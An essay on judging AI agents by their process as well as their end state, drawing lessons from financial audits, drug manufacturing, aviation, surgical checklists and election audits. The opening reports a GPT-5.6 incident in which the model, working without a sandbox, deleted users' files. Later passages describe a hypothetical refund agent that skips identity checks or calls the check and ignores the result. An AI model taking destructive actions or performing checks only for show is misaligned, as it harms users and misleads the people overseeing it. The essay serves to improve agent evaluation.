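GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, deleted files belonging to real users. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases, all in a mode that gave the model full access to the computer without a sandbox. A sandbox is a barrier that limits what a program can reach. While trying to change a setting that holds the location of a directory, the model accidentally wiped the user's entire home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and said it was extremely rare. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes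 User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, also mentions the loss of whole operational databases. But the entry's explanation is AI-generated and based on a press article, so it adds little independent evidence.

OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in tests that imitate web browsing and office work. A company would still need the absolute rate of such actions to estimate its expected loss, but it can reduce the loss without knowing the rate by limiting what the agent can reach. After the July deletions, OpenAI began steering users towards safer permission modes. A company can also deny the agent access to its off-site backups so that the agent can't delete them by mistake.

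## Fields that fail a good result reached by a bad process

Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage it can do, but the travel company still has to decide how to judge run E, in which the right customer got the right refund although the agent never checked who she was. Auditors, drug regulators and airlines deal with similar cases, and none of them lets a good result excuse a bad process. They differ in how they treat the result. An auditor can accept a company's accounts and still condemn the way it produces them. A drug regulator can reject the drug. An airline accepts the completed flight but records what the crew did wrong.

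### Financial auditing

A company's financial statements show what it earned, owns and owes. Most investors can't check these figures themselves, so an independent auditor does. At many US public companies, the auditor gives two opinions, one on the figures and one on the company's internal controls. A control is a procedure for preventing or catching errors and fraud, such as a rule that a manager must approve every large refund.

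The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that oversees auditors, sets the rules for these audits. Under its standard *AS 2201*, a fault in the controls is a *material weakness* if it creates a reasonable possibility that nobody will prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. A material misstatement is an error in the statements large enough to matter to investors. The fault's severity doesn't depend on whether such an error has occurred. An auditor who finds a material weakness must normally give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the statements contain no material error.

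The auditor might test the figures by comparing the refunds in the accounts with the company's bank statements. To test a control, she asks whether it would work if people followed it, and then whether they do. If the travel company had no rule about identity checks, its controls would have a fault in design. In run E the rule exists but the agent ignores it, which is a fault in operation.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence about a control, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone isn't enough to conclude that a control works. The ranking applies quite well to agents. An agent's claim that it checked the customer's identity is like an employee's answer, and the identity service's log is like a document. A tester would get the strongest evidence by repeating the lookup and comparing the answers.

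An auditor may not infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the figures, so accurate figures can't replace tests of the control, although they can affect how much testing she does. Good controls can't replace tests of the figures either. But errors in the figures are evidence against the controls, because a working control should have caught them. An evaluator of agents could likewise treat a wrong end state as evidence of a faulty process without taking a correct one as proof that the process was sound.

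Many companies also separate duties, so that different employees approve, make and record a payment. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and colleagues may notice a careless mistake. If a small company has too few accounting staff for this, the auditor examines whether its alternative controls work. The requirement is closer to a precondition than to a script, because any arrangement that prevents the error can satisfy it.

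The travel company's agent checks identities, approves refunds and pays them, three jobs that a careful company would divide among its staff. The company could separate them by blocking the refund tool from paying until the identity service confirms the check. Using a second copy of the same model as the approver would be weaker, since both copies may make the same mistake. Auditors face a related limit when employees collude to get around a control.

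Congress introduced these audits in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. One set of correct figures is not enough for investors, because they will also rely on the company's future statements. According to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 4*, a reported material weakness may leave investors unsure whether the company's reporting is reliable.

The seriousness of a weakness depends partly on how much money it puts at risk. Run E involved 120 dollars. If the agent skips the check for every refund and the company pays 200 such refunds a day, the exposure is 24,000 dollars a day, even if every caller so far has been genuine. A single lapse wouldn't be enough to establish a weakness, though, because an auditor can find a control effective even when people sometimes deviate from it. She also considers whether another control would catch the error.

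The auditor assesses the controls as a whole on a particular date, while most agent tests assess each run. Cao and colleagues and Levy and colleagues use scores that fall to zero when a successful run breaks a rule, which in effect merges the auditor's two opinions into one. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* reports task success and rule-following separately, which is closer to the auditor's practice.

The auditors' definition of a weakness excludes a failure that causes a loss if the accounts record the loss correctly, and testers shouldn't copy this gap. Guidance from the North Carolina State Treasurer gives the example of inventory tags that fail to protect a company's stock. If a physical count reveals the loss, the tags' failure isn't a material weakness because the accounts will correctly show less stock, even though the company has still lost it. Similarly, a nightly check that lists every wrong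 refund would keep the travel company's accounts correct without recovering any of the money.

An agent also falls between the two kinds of control that auditors are used to, manual and automatic. People lapse, so auditors test their work repeatedly. A fully automatic control doesn't lapse in this way, so an auditor may rely on last year's test of it if she verifies that the program hasn't changed and that the company still controls who can alter it. The code in τ-bench that rejects a payment method missing from the customer's profile could qualify. But a language model may follow a written instruction to check the customer's identity in one run and ignore it in the next, so its compliance needs repeated testing, as a clerk's would.

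### Drug manufacture

Measuring a tablet's strength usually destroys it, so a manufacturer can test only a sample. Suppose that in a batch of a million tablets, one in a thousand contains too little of the drug. If the manufacturer tests 30 tablets, there is about a 97% chance (0.999^30) that all of them pass and the 1,000 weak tablets go on sale. By the rule of three, it would have to test about 3,000 tablets to have a 95% chance of finding at least one weak tablet.

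A record of how the factory made the batch can cover every tablet in the batch. If the machine mixed the powder for half the required time, all the tablets are suspect, including those nobody tested.

US law regulates how drugs are made as well as the drugs themselves. Section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in govinfo's *Adulterated drugs and devices*, treats a drug as adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make, process, pack or hold it don't conform to "current good manufacturing practice". The stated purpose of that practice is to assure the drug's safety, identity, strength, quality and purity. But the clause doesn't require a defect in the drug itself, so good test results alone don't make a batch lawful. A neighbouring clause covers drugs prepared in insanitary conditions that *may* have contaminated them, so the possibility of harm is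 enough, as it is with a material weakness.

Part 211 of the federal regulations (eCFR, 1978) details the minimum good manufacturing practice for most finished drugs. A manufacturer can exceed the minimum but can't omit any part of it in exchange for better test results.

US drug law treats failing a product test as a separate offence from breaching good manufacturing practice. A compliance guide from the US drug regulator (FDA, 1980) gives standard wording for charging a company whose drug is weaker than its label claims, and adds that such a failure may point to a wider breach of good manufacturing practice. For imports, FDA's *Import Alert 66-78* has one charge for drugs that appear adulterated because of harmful impurities and another for drugs whose manufacture appears to violate good practice. Either charge can lead inspectors to refuse a shipment.

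An inspector who arrives after a batch is finished has to rely on honest records to check how it was made. A worker who can delete a failed test result can make a bad batch look compliant. Factories therefore need an audit trail, a record of who entered or changed each piece of data and when, that the people whose work it describes can't alter. Agent testers need logs that the agent can't edit for the same reason.

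The comparison with agents is also weaker because a program can compare every record in a database before and after a run without damaging any of them. A tester doesn't have to rely on a sample of 30 rows in a million, so the end state of a single run is better evidence than a handful of tablets, as long as everything that matters is in the database.

Drug manufacturers want every tablet to be the same and can prescribe each step in advance, but a travel company can't do this because its customers ask for different things. Drug manufacturing is therefore a good precedent for checking how an agent worked and protecting the records, but a poor reason to make the agent follow a script.

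Rejecting a whole batch because the manufacturer broke a rule can also deprive patients of tablets that are fine. An evaluator of agents can avoid a similar loss by failing the run but leaving the refund in place. The customer in run E was entitled to her 120 dollars, and taking the money back because the agent had skipped a check would add a second error.

### Aviation

Before landing, an airliner should settle into a steady descent on the right path, at the right speed, and with its wheels down and wing flaps set. Airlines set limits for each of these, along with one or more "gates", which are points in the descent by which the crew must be within the limits. An approach outside the limits at a gate is *unstable*, and most airlines then require a *go-around*, in which the crew breaks off the landing, climbs and tries again.

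Crews seldom go around when an approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a Flight Safety Foundation report, collects earlier estimates that 3.5% to 4.0% of approaches are unstable and that 95% to 97% of crews in that situation continue to land. In the foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), an official rounds these figures to 4% of approaches being unstable and 3% of those leading to a go-around. At those rates, 40,000 of every million approaches would be unstable, and 38,800 of those would end in a landing that broke the rules. Nearly all the passengers would get off the plane as usual. A test that checked only whether the plane arrived would pass these landings, which in agent evaluation would count as corrupt successes.

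Airlines can find badly flown approaches that ended in safe landings because an aircraft records its speed, height, rate of descent and many other values throughout the flight. In flight data monitoring, a program reads the recording afterwards and reports each exceedance, which is a value that went outside its limit. The report doesn't depend on how the landing turned out or on what the pilots remember.

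Whether a programme flags an approach as unstable depends on its threshold. Several organisations told Blajev and Curtis off the record that their programmes report an approach only if it exceeds more than one limit. A shared safety programme of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts an approach as unstable only if it exceeds more than two limits.

| Limits exceeded | Most airline policies | Monitoring at those organisations | FAA programme |
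|---|---|---|---|
| One | Go around | No report | Not unstable |
| Two | Go around | Report | Not unstable |
| Three | Go around | Report | Unstable |

A crew that exceeds one approach limit and still lands has broken most airlines' policy, but neither count includes that landing. Published rates of unstable approaches may therefore understate how often crews break the rules. Comparisons of violation rates between two agent tests have the same problem.

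The reason for the rule is that unstable approaches turn up in accidents much more often than in ordinary flights. The airlines' trade association reports in IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* that an unstable approach contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. If 4% of approaches are unstable, the accident rate on unstable approaches relative to stable ones is roughly

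(0.26 / 0.04) / (0.74 / 0.96) ≈ 8.4

So an unstable approach would be about eight times as likely to end in an accident. The estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different sources and periods. Investigators also look harder at an approach after a crash, and may find instability that nobody would have noticed after a safe landing.

People can take eight times the usual risk without noticing. Suppose there were one such accident in every million approaches. Because unstable approaches make up 4% of all approaches but precede 26% of the accidents, about one in 150,000 of them would end in an accident. A pilot could land from unstable approaches for a whole career without having one.

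Pilots' own accounts are consistent with this. Blajev and Curtis report a survey of 2,340 pilots, some of whom recalled continuing an unstable approach. On a six-point scale of agreement, these pilots averaged about 4.7 for the statement that the landing was normal and about 1.5 for the statement that it was hard or rough. They still tended to agree that they should have decided differently, averaging about 4.1, compared with 1.4 among pilots who recalled a go-around. Fewer than half said that their company reprimands pilots for landing from an unstable approach.

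The rule also has limits. Just over half of the landings in which an aircraft ran off the runway followed a fully stable approach and went wrong only during the landing itself, so a check of the approach alone would have passed those crews. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits, so a rule that forced a go-around after every trivial deviation could make flying more dangerous.

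Blajev and Curtis estimate that a decision to go around could prevent 54% of all accidents. The estimate looks doubtful because it seems to come from multiplying the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have prevented (83%). Runway excursions are only one kind of approach and landing accident, and the others may be harder or easier to prevent by going around.

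Pilots in the survey didn't find the criteria realistic, and the report partly agrees. It says the Foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds when the risk is very low, and it proposes new criteria to be tested. It also recommends that airlines follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew, and install automatic alerts where they can. Some airlines report compliance close to 100%, so widespread rule-breaking isn't inevitable.

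Agent developers can copy much of this. An action history, like a flight recording, lets a tester find a dangerous step before it has harmed anyone. An alert during the run would be better still, because the agent or a person could then stop the run. The agent's nearest equivalent to a go-around is to stop and hand the case to a human colleague. The customer then has to wait, and the handover note may be wrong, as it was for the supposed Gold member, so the travel company should require a handover only when continuing would be riskier.

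### How a good outcome affects the verdict

If the travel company had experienced staff read each run and decide whether the agent acted sensibly, their judgment would probably depend on how the run turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that people rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well, even when they know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

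In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

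Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, the students rated successful decisions 0.70 points higher on average. They rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Many remembered their answer to the earlier version of a case and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

A student might have suspected that the physician knew something about the patient that the description left out. Baron and Hershey addressed this by using gambles. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The 40 participants could assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome and that the man knew no more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

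People showed the bias even when they rejected it in principle. Baron and Hershey asked eight students from the first experiment whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. As a group, those seven still rated the cases with good outcomes higher, and so did each of the four who said they hadn't taken the outcome into account.

The first experiment was small, but a much larger one supports it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online and published their analysis plan in advance. Each participant saw only one outcome, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The decision to operate scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online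 atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt to replicate the study and marks it successful.

Unlike in the old study, most participants in the new one thought that outcomes *should* count, which means many of them were following their own standard. The 44 people who said the outcome should probably or definitely not count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), but with so few people the size of that gap is uncertain. Aiyer and colleagues used only one scenario. They also had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so their study can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

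Baron and Hershey point out that a decision's outcome can be fair evidence of its quality when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. People can also learn how likely each outcome is from the results of a series of similar decisions. Both points support end-state scoring when the tester has no action history, or when she has many runs and wants to know how often they go wrong. Neither justifies excusing a missing identity check that she can see in the log of run E.

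Suppose the company's staff read two versions of run E that differ only in who was calling. The caller is the customer in the first version and, in the second, a thief who knows the customer's name and has taken over the customer's payment account. The agent does the same things in both and can't tell the callers apart because it doesn't check. If the staff pass the first version and fail the second, their grades depend on who called rather than on what the agent did.

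The company can reduce this problem by writing its rules before anyone sees the runs and by hiding the final result from whoever judges the steps. A different person or a program can then check the end state. The experiments involved people, so they don't establish that language-model judges have the same bias, but hiding the result from them takes little effort. Hiding it isn't always possible, because a later step may reveal it.

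### Why these fields don't rely on results

In all three fields a bad process usually does no visible harm, so it takes many results to reveal one. Suppose one refund caller in 2,000 is an impostor, and two agents are equally good except that one always checks identities and the other never does. If a tester gives each agent 100 randomly chosen callers, the agent that never checks has a 95% chance of meeting no impostor, in which case the end states would show no difference between the agents. The tester would need about 6,000 callers for a 95% chance of including at least one impostor. The action history would show the difference between the agents on the first call.

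That advantage matters only if the broken rule is related to the harm, which is doubtful for the ban on combining text with a tool call. Airlines have accident statistics that connect unstable approaches with crashes, but a company with a new agent has no such data. It has to explain how breaking each rule could hurt someone, and it should drop any rule for which nobody can.

Harm may also appear long after the inspection. Investors may have bought shares by the time anyone finds an error in the accounts, and a patient who took a weak tablet may never learn why she didn't recover. The wrong phone number from run C does no damage until somebody needs to call that customer. Aviation is different, because a crew that runs off the runway finds out within seconds. Airlines need to watch the approach because accidents are rare and severe.

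Sampling matters in each field, but in different ways. An auditor examines evidence for only some of the figures, and a drug manufacturer tests only some of the tablets. An airline knows how every flight ended, but few of its safe landings may have combined a fast approach with a wet runway and a strong tail wind. Agent tests are most like the airline's case. A program can check the whole database after every run, but the runs cover only a small part of what customers will ask for and what can go wrong.

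Defenders of end-state scoring can reasonably reply that a tester can make rare events common, as OpenAI does in its tests for destructive actions. If half the callers in a test are impostors, an agent that never checks identities will pay about half its refunds to the wrong people. A test of ten calls would miss such an agent only about one time in a thousand. But an auditor can't arrange for half of a company's customers to be thieves, and an airline can't send passengers through a storm to find out whether the crew will abandon the landing.

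Checking the end state works less well for a fault such as making a private code repository public for a few minutes, which does harm only if a stranger happens to find the code in that time. For the end state to reveal the fault, the tester would have to simulate the stranger copying the code and whatever happened to it afterwards. It is easier to forbid the agent from making the repository public and check the action history.

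## Fields where checking the process was not enough

A required step protects people only if it prevents harm and somebody does it properly. Medicine has decades of evidence on both points, because hospitals record what their staff do as well as how many patients die. Election officials can confirm a result without trusting the machines that counted the votes. Both fields support the case for end-state scoring more than auditing, drug manufacture or aviation do.

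### Measuring care by steps or by deaths

*The year of transparency*, an article on heart care in the Netherlands, recounts that in 1966 Avedis Donabedian described three kinds of indicator for the quality of medical care: structure, process and outcome. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* gives examples of each. Structure is what the hospital has, such as specialists and equipment. Process is what the staff do for a patient, such as choosing the right drug. Outcome is what happens to the patient as a result, such as dying after surgery or having to return to hospital. For the travel company's agent, structure would include its tools and permissions, process would be its action history, and outcome would be the end state.

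Patients care most about outcomes, but outcomes depend on more than the quality of care. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) notes that two hospitals' results may also differ because of their patients, how they collected the data, or chance.

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how much chance matters. They chose heart attacks because trials had proved that four kinds of drug save lives: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. They assumed that 30% of patients die if a hospital uses none of these drugs and 14% die if it makes the best use of them. They then imagined two hospitals with identical patients that each treat 450 heart attacks a year. Hospital A uses none of the drugs, while Hospital B uses them to some extent, so fewer of its patients die.

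The table shows how long an inspector would have to collect data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Deaths at hospital B | Time needed, comparing deaths | Time needed, comparing treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 year | Less than 2 weeks |
| 25% | 3 years | About 3 weeks |
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

In the middle row, the inspector needs 1,350 patients from each hospital if she compares deaths, but only 27 if she compares treatment. The hospitals' use of the treatments differs by 31 percentage points, but their death rates differ by only 5, because many patients would survive without the drugs and others die despite them. The required sample shrinks roughly with the square of the difference, so she needs far fewer patients to detect a gap six times as wide.

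Comparing hospital B with one that never uses the treatments makes the process measure look better than it should, because any use is then easy to detect. If one hospital used the treatments half the time and the other 56% of the time, the same kind of calculation shows that the inspector would need about 1,000 patients from each, or more than two years of data, to tell them apart. Comparing deaths would still take more than 50 years.

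The calculation also assumes that the inspector knows which steps save lives. Mant and Hicks acknowledge that other factors matter too, such as the skill of the team that treats cardiac arrests, and that measuring deaths becomes more useful if those factors have a large effect. They consider it inappropriate to monitor a process without evidence that it improves outcomes.

### How little the measured steps explained

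*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) tested process measures published by hospitals' official overseers, using data from 962 US hospitals in 2002 and 2003. The measures included whether patients received aspirin, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors, how soon staff restored blood flow to the heart, and whether they advised smokers to quit. The study compared each hospital's record on these measures with its 30-day death rate among heart-attack patients aged 66 or older, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

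Some of the measures were correlated with deaths, but together they explained only 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals. A patient choosing a hospital by these scores would have learned little about her chance of surviving the month.

Trials had shown for years that the drugs work. But process scores can explain little of the difference in death rates between hospitals if most hospitals already do what the measures require. In the model by Mant and Hicks, raising a hospital's use of the treatments from 90% to 95% would lower its death rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which chance could easily hide. Advice to stop smoking may also add years to a patient's life without affecting whether she survives the next 30 days.

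Other research is inconsistent. The systematic review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* found 36 relevant studies. Two of them used checklists to review patients' notes. In one, hospitals that followed the recommended steps more closely had lower mortality; in the other, they did not.

An agent could likewise follow every rule on a company's list and still do poor work, because the list leaves out most of what makes the work good. The hospital study recommends measuring several processes along with outcomes.

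### Ontario's surgical checklists

The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. During these pauses, members confirm the patient's identity and operation, introduce themselves by name, and check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0% after the hospitals introduced the checklist.

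Hospitals in many countries quickly adopted the surgical safety checklist. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

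Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop the checklist, objected that the study was too small. He pointed out in *When checklists work and when they don’t* that many of the operations, such as those on eyes, carry almost no risk of death. Urbach and colleagues reply that more than 200,000 operations were enough to reveal effects as large as those in earlier studies. The two positions are compatible, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out a halving but not a modest benefit. If the small drop was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in the second period.

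Gawande's other objection was that many teams probably weren't using the checklist. Ontario's hospitals themselves reported using it in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and at least 98% after that, but Ontario hadn't required any team training. Gawande writes that UK hospitals reported almost universal adoption after a similar order, but observers found that staff followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases. He compares the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

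Direct observation in the United States also casts doubt on hospitals' reports. Colorado hospitals said that surgical safety checklists were standard practice. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to ten of these hospitals and collected 854 observations. As the title indicates, compliance was suboptimal.

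Researchers can distinguish a useless checklist from an unused one by looking only at operations where the team completed it. Researchers did this at a Dutch hospital, where teams fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations. Compared with before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for those patients and 57% higher for patients whose teams completed none of it. The checklist is very unlikely to have caused that increase, because it wasn't used on those patients. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) explain in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. Much of the apparent benefit therefore comes from comparing safer operations with more dangerous ones.

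The dispute continued in 2019, when Urbach and Justin Dimick debated Alex Haynes and Gawande in *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Haynes and Gawande cited Scotland, where surgical deaths fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, while deaths among patients who had no surgery didn't fall in the same way. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a later review, gives the fall in surgical deaths as 36.6%. Haynes and Gawande also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme. Urbach and Dimick answered that deaths didn't fall across the state as a whole, and that hospitals that finish such a programme differ from those that don't. The only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no statistically significant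 drop in deaths.

Haynes and Gawande accept that the surgical checklist's effect may be inseparable from the training that comes with it. That seems the most reasonable interpretation of the results in Scotland and South Carolina, but it doesn't establish what happened in Ontario. The checklist's steps may have little effect on deaths in modern hospitals, where many were already routine, or staff may have ticked the boxes without taking the steps. In either case, officials couldn't infer from 98% compliance that surgery had become safer.

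A company that scores an agent's steps faces both problems. A required step may not matter, and an agent may call the identity tool without using the result.

### Checking an election without trusting the machines

Voting machines run complex software that nobody can realistically prove is free of errors. In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) therefore proposes requiring voting systems to be *software independent*, meaning that an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable error in the result.

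Rivest applies the definition by imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all the software. On a touchscreen machine that keeps no paper record, the attacker could change the winner and leave nothing for anyone to check. In an optical-scan system, voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them. The attacker could falsify the scanner's count but not the marks on the paper, so officials could discover the fraud with a hand count and correct the result without a new election.

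Testing voting machines before an election is less reliable than verifying the results, partly because malicious software might behave well when it recognises a test. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

Officials can do this without counting every ballot by hand. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence stays weak, they count all the ballots. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported result is wrong.

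Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe a version with a 10% risk limit that auditors can calculate by hand. Suppose the machines report that the winner of a two-candidate race got 60% of the votes. The auditors allow one percentage point for error, which leaves 59%, and proceed as follows:

1. They set a running score, *T*, to 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random.
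3. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, they multiply *T* by 2 × 0.59, or 1.18. If it shows a vote for the loser, they multiply *T* by 2 × 0.41, or 0.82.
4. If *T* is above 9.9, they stop and accept the result. If it is below 0.011, they count all the ballots. Otherwise, they draw another.

*T* measures how much better the sample fits a 59% share for the winner than a tie. If the first 14 ballots are all for the winner, *T* reaches 1.18^14, or 10.15, and the audit ends. The audit usually takes longer because ballots for the loser lower *T*.

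A closer race needs a larger sample. If the winner reportedly got 52%, the multipliers are only 1.02 and 0.98, so each ballot hardly changes *T*.

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots expected, paper only | Ballots needed, paper against machine records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10 points | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4 points | 3,860 | 120 |

Halving the margin from 20 points to 10 quadruples the sample in the third column. The last column is for a *comparison audit*, in which auditors check each sampled ballot against the machine's record of that ballot. If they find no discrepancies, they can stop after 4.8/*m* ballots, where *m* is the margin as a share of all ballots cast, so halving the margin only doubles the sample. But if the machine gave the winner a vote that the paper shows for the loser, the auditors must examine another 7/*m* ballots, or 70 at a 10-point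 margin. The method also requires machines that store a separate record for every ballot.

The number of ballots auditors need to read hardly depends on the size of the electorate. In California's 2008 presidential election, 13.7 million people voted and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed his victory by reading about 97 ballots.

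### Why the audit still needs a sound process

If somebody swapped ballots in storage until the paper matched a false machine count, even a full hand count would confirm the wrong winner. Officials therefore have to show that nobody added, removed or altered ballots after the vote. Lindeman and Stark call for evidence that staff followed the storage rules, and warn that without it a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". *PROVIDENCE* (2022), which presents a newer audit method, describes a trustworthy election as having two parts, this *compliance audit* and the risk-limiting audit.

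The paper record also has to match what voters wanted. Ballots that voters mark themselves are the best evidence. Some machines print a record for the voter to check, but voters may not look at it and printers can jam.

To draw ballots at random, auditors also need a manifest, a list of how many ballots each box or bag contains. If they took these numbers from the scanners, they would be relying on the software again. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explains that workers usually count the ballots in every batch by hand instead. They may therefore count millions of sheets before auditors read the votes on only 97 ballots. The paper proposes methods that work with rougher manifests, which officials could make by weighing the ballots.

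Some faults would not show up in any count of the votes. Rivest gives the example of a touchscreen that displays one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others. The paper record would accurately show the votes cast, including any that the display had influenced.

The travel company could apply the same idea to its agent. If the bank's statement shows the refund and the hotel's own system shows the cancellation, the company can confirm both without trusting the agent or understanding how it works. An election audit can tolerate a few misread ballots because it only has to confirm who won. But every customer cares about her own booking, so the company should compare all its refunds with the bank's records.

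### Holding people to account for process or outcome

Psychologists have studied whether people decide better when they must justify their methods or when they must answer for their results. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability leads to more careful, self-critical thinking only when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. That person must also be well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reached their decision than about a particular outcome. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed to a choice tend to defend it.

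In a 2017 study, Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for process were better at sharing useful knowledge. People held accountable for both made better forecasts than those held accountable for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those held accountable for accuracy alone.

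The tournament suited outcome accountability because each question eventually had a clear answer and forecasters could learn from many of them. An agent that skips identity checks gets no such feedback if nearly all its callers are genuine. These experiments also studied people, who want to look good or be right, so they are weak evidence about how a language model would respond to being scored on process or outcomes.

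### When each kind of check is enough

Checking the result is enough if the result is observable, complete and independently recorded. A result is observable if the tester can see it before she has to decide, and if she can distinguish the difference she is looking for from chance. Hospital deaths often don't meet this condition. A result is complete if it covers everything the company cares about, including effects on other people. It is independently recorded if the agent can't create or alter the evidence, as a scanner can't alter a paper ballot. A vote count meets all three conditions when the paper ballots are secure.

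Checking the process is misleading if the required steps have little effect on the result, as may be true of some hospital measures, or if people or agents can easily perform the steps without serving their purpose. The travel company's five runs show how these conditions apply, assuming the company records its data independently of the agent.

| Run | Is checking the result enough? | How checking the steps could mislead |
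|---|---|---|
| A | It confirms the cancellation and the refund, but not that the agent checked who was asking | A fixed script could fail equally good work done in another order |
| B | Yes, because both bookings are still in place and there is no refund | The agent checked the customer's identity, so a test of that step alone would pass it |
| C | Yes, if the comparison covers other customers' records | The agent took every required step, so a test that looks only for those steps would pass it |
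| D | Only if the record includes the e-mail to the April hotel | A ban on ever reversing a cancellation would also fail an agent that fixed its mistake before any e-mail went out |
| E | No, because the database doesn't show whether the agent checked who was asking | Requiring only a call to the identity tool would pass an agent that ignored the answer |

Because of Run E, the company needs a rule about identity checks, but it should first find out whether the rule works. It could send the agent simulated impostors and record both whether the agent calls the identity tool and whether it pays them. Ontario had no comparable measure of what its surgical teams did, so it couldn't tell whether the checklist was ineffective or the teams weren't using it. If the agent calls the tool and still pays impostors, the company should stop giving it credit for the call and require it to act on the tool's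 answer.
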